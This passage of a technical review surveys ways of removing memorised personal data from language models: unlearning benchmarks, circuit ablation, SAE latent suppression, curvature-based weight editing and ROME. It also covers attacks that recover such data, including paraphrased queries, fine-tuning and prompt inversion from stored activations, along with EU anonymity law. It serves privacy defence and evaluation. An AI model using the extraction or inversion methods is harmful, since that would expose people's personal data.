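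Results also depend on the text used in the test. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested removal on both the strange sequences that researchers usually plant and text that resembles ordinary training data. Integrated gradients limited the damage to the model in both cases but had trouble removing the ordinary text, and pruning had trouble removing either. Personal data may fall in between, because a phone number is an unusual string that often appears in an ordinary sentence.

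In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included 1,200 synthetic profiles with details such as email addresses, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. To plant this data in known weights, they split the profiles into six groups and let each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept, so the right weights to change made up 15% of those eligible. A method that chose eligible weights at random would therefore be right 15% of the time.

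Leading unlearning methods suppressed the planted details in the output, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient-based method that was given the correct weights erased the data well and resisted the attacks. This is the best evidence here that good localisation would help. It is weaker evidence of how badly the methods do on ordinary models, because there is no reason to expect normal training to store a person's details in a random 5% of a model's weights.

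### Editing neurons and circuits

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) compared several defences in six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had each write 10,000 texts from an empty prompt. They counted the names, locations and national or ethnic groups in these texts that also appeared in the cases, leaving out any that the model had produced before fine-tuning.

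Their own method, PATCH, works in four steps:

1. For each kind of data, take 1,000 passages and replace the personal detail with another of the same kind, so that "John Smith" becomes "Heidi Smith".
2. Score the model's edges with EAP-IG, and keep the top 1% or 5%.
3. Find the edges that the circuits for all three kinds of data share.
4. Ablate those edges with zeros or averages.

The table compares the defences in GPT-2 Large. Recall is the share of personal details in the training data that the model revealed, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better for both.

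| Defence | Recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 9.1 |
| Editing privacy neurons (APNEAP) | 7.1% | less than 1 point higher |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8) | 5.4% | 12.0 |
| PATCH | about 1.8% | less than 1 point higher |

Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. PATCH has no such guarantee, but it leaked less and raised perplexity less here. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because the abstract gives a reduction in recall of up to 65% while the results section gives 80–86%. A recall of 1.8% also isn't negligible, since the court documents contain about 64,000 tagged names, and 1.8% of that is more than 1,100.

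It is also unclear whether PATCH removes something specific to personal data. It ablates the edges shared by the circuits for names, locations and ethnic groups, and these edges may help the model fill in any detail. This would fit Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their tasks. Measuring perplexity would reveal general damage but could miss a narrower loss, such as trouble repeating a name the user had just given.

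Combining PATCH with differential privacy reduced recall further, to about 1% in GPT-2 Large. But about 80% of the personal details this model produced were real details from the training data, compared with 40% in the undefended model, so an attacker would have more reason to trust the few they found. The combination also weakens the formal guarantee, because the circuit search uses private data and ε doesn't account for that. Hughes and colleagues suggest searching for the circuit on a separate dataset when a strict guarantee matters.

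### Suppressing latents

Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, tried to stop models from revealing email addresses. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on emails from the energy company Enron and asked it for the addresses of 3,300 people, using four prompt templates for each. The model gave the right address for about 680 of the 13,200 prompts (5.15%).

The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 9, where a probe best distinguished texts with email addresses from texts without them. They ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on addresses. Each time the model generated a token, they set the top-ranked latents to zero at the preceding token. Suppressing 2,000 latents reduced the leak rate to 0.01%, or about one prompt. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only from 58.5% to 58.1%.

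Frikha and colleagues conclude that latents are better targets than neurons, because setting 2,000 neurons to zero reduced leaks equally but lowered accuracy to 55.4%. This comparison is unfair because 2,000 is about 3% of the SAE's 65,536 latents but about 87% of the "neurons", which are the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream. The difference was much smaller when they steered the model away from email addresses. The best version with the SAE had no leaks and 58.2% accuracy, while the same method without the SAE had a 0.03% leak rate and 58.1% accuracy. With a plain difference of averages, steering worked better without the SAE. At a strength that eliminated leaks in both versions, accuracy was 57.3% without it and 56.6% with it.

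The experiment shows that suppressing a representation of email addresses can prevent these leaks, but it gives little reason to prefer an SAE. The intervention may also stop the model from writing *any* email address, including one in the prompt, and benchmarks of science and everyday knowledge wouldn't reveal this. The addresses stay in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the intervention can still try to extract them.

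### Separating recitation by loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire changed the model's weights. They wanted to reduce recitation in general, without listing the texts to remove.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in some direction. A memorised text has high curvature in the directions that matter to it, and these directions differ from text to text. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and 1 in a direction that all of them share. Averaged over the texts, the curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 in each text's own direction and 1 in the shared direction. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove recitation first.

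Calculating the curvature between every pair of weights is impractical in a large model, so the researchers approximate it separately for each weight matrix. They find the main directions of the matrix's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs, and estimate

*curvature of output direction i and input direction j ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ*

Here *μⱼ* is the average squared size of the inputs along direction *j*, and *λᵢ* is the average squared gradient along direction *i*. The method keeps the pairs of directions with the highest products *λᵢμⱼ* until they reach a chosen share of the total, and sets the matrix's other coefficients to zero. If the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. These add up to 20, so keeping 60% of the total leaves only the pair with product 12.

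The researchers applied this edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They tested it on passages where the model, before the edit, had recited the next 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to develop the edit, exact recitation fell to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a method trained on examples of what to forget, reduced it only to 60%.

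The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% when it had to recall facts without one and 66–74% in mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote the same correct steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on common facts. Many private facts are rare, so the edit might remove them too, but the researchers didn't test it on personal data.

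Curvature may not be essential to this result. The researchers also tried a standard decomposition of the weight matrices, which ignores curvature, and discarded the smallest components. In the 7B model, this reduced exact recitation to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on quotations, at a similar perplexity. In a 1B model, the curvature method did better on quotations, reducing exact recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the standard decomposition.

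### Editing a fact where it seems to be stored

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022. It changes one fact by editing one MLP matrix. They chose the layer using causal tracing, here a form of denoising that starts from a prompt with random noise added to the subject's name. Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had the strongest effects.

ROME treats the MLP's output matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value, which carries facts about it. It takes the subject's key *k*, finds a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, and computes

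*new W = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (u · k), with u = C⁻¹k*

where *C* records how keys usually vary. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. Other subjects change in proportion to how much their keys overlap with *u*. If *C* made no difference and all keys had length 1, a subject whose key had a dot product of 0.6 with *k* would receive 60% of the change. Including *C* reduces such side effects for common keys.

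In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit works best in the layer where tracing finds the fact. They found that tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer was best for overwriting a fact. They also tried variants such as erasing and amplifying facts. Tracing was related to success in one of these, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

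An edit can work in a different layer from the one that retrieves a fact. Suppose layer 6 retrieves a person's old address and layer 10 passes it on. An edit in layer 10 can replace it with a new address, so the output changes even though layer 6 still retrieves the old one. That may be fine for correcting a fact, but it is a poor way to delete one. The result is also consistent with LACUNA, where knowing the right weights helped, because causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, and these may not reveal which weights to erase.

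### Checking whether the data are gone

Suppose a model reveals the birth cities of 50 people on a fixed set of test prompts, and after an edit it reveals 5, a 90% reduction. When researchers paraphrase the prompts, the edited model reveals 30. If the unedited model reveals the same 50 cities on the paraphrases, the reduction there is only 40%, and at least 25 of the 45 cities that seemed to be gone are still in the model.

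The other 20 birth cities may be gone from the model or only harder to extract. The researchers could test this by fine-tuning the edited model on some people's cities and checking whether it recovers the others. If it recovers 10 of the 20, while a model that never saw these people guesses 2 correctly, the edit probably left traces of most of those 10. They could also train a probe to read the birth city from the edited model's intermediate layers and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on a model that never saw the data.

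The published defences have passed few tests like these. The attack on PATCH included no questions about a particular person, and PrivacyScalpel used only four wordings. When Merullo and colleagues shifted their prompts, the edited model's average exact match with the memorised text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring it back. Boglioni and colleagues cite several studies in which unlearned knowledge returned after more training or a crafted attack. They also cite a study which found that models often store knowledge that doesn't appear in their output.

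### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Storing or sharing a model's activations is a privacy risk because the prompt could in principle be recovered from them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under common assumptions about architecture and training, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final activation. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no matches in about 5 billion comparisons between the activations of real prompts.

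An algorithm called SIPIT can recover a prompt from a model's stored activations. Later tokens don't affect an activation, so SIPIT can work from left to right, testing candidate tokens against each stored activation. In GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts in compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

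To use SIPIT, an attacker needs the model and the activations at every position of one layer. The final activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study, describes the difficulty as computational, since only one text is correct. Noise that is large compared with the distances between activations can break SIPIT's guarantee, but an attacker might still recover part of the text.

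Interpretability researchers often save large numbers of activations to train SAEs. If the activations come from private conversations, storing vectors instead of text doesn't make the data anonymous. Feature dashboards, the web pages that show which texts activate a latent, can reveal personal data more directly. A latent for phone numbers will have phone numbers among its top examples, so a dashboard built on private text would collect them in one place. Using public text, screening the examples, or showing only the latent's label reduces this risk.

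### When is a model anonymous?

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters aren't personal data, because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't cover activations computed from a user's prompt. They propose that the law impose the same duties on systems that store these activations as on systems that store the prompts.

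The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious view of model weights in Opinion 28/2024, published that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

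A low leak rate on fixed prompts covers only part of this test, because it doesn't measure leaks under other wordings or attacks on the weights. Even if PrivacyScalpel's 13,200 prompts had been independent, finding no leaks would show with 95% confidence only that the rate for prompts of that kind was below about 0.02%. If a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model, read its activations and switch off any intervention that runs alongside it, so the assessment should include those attacks. Keeping the weights private makes these attacks harder for outsiders, but the developer can still carry them out.
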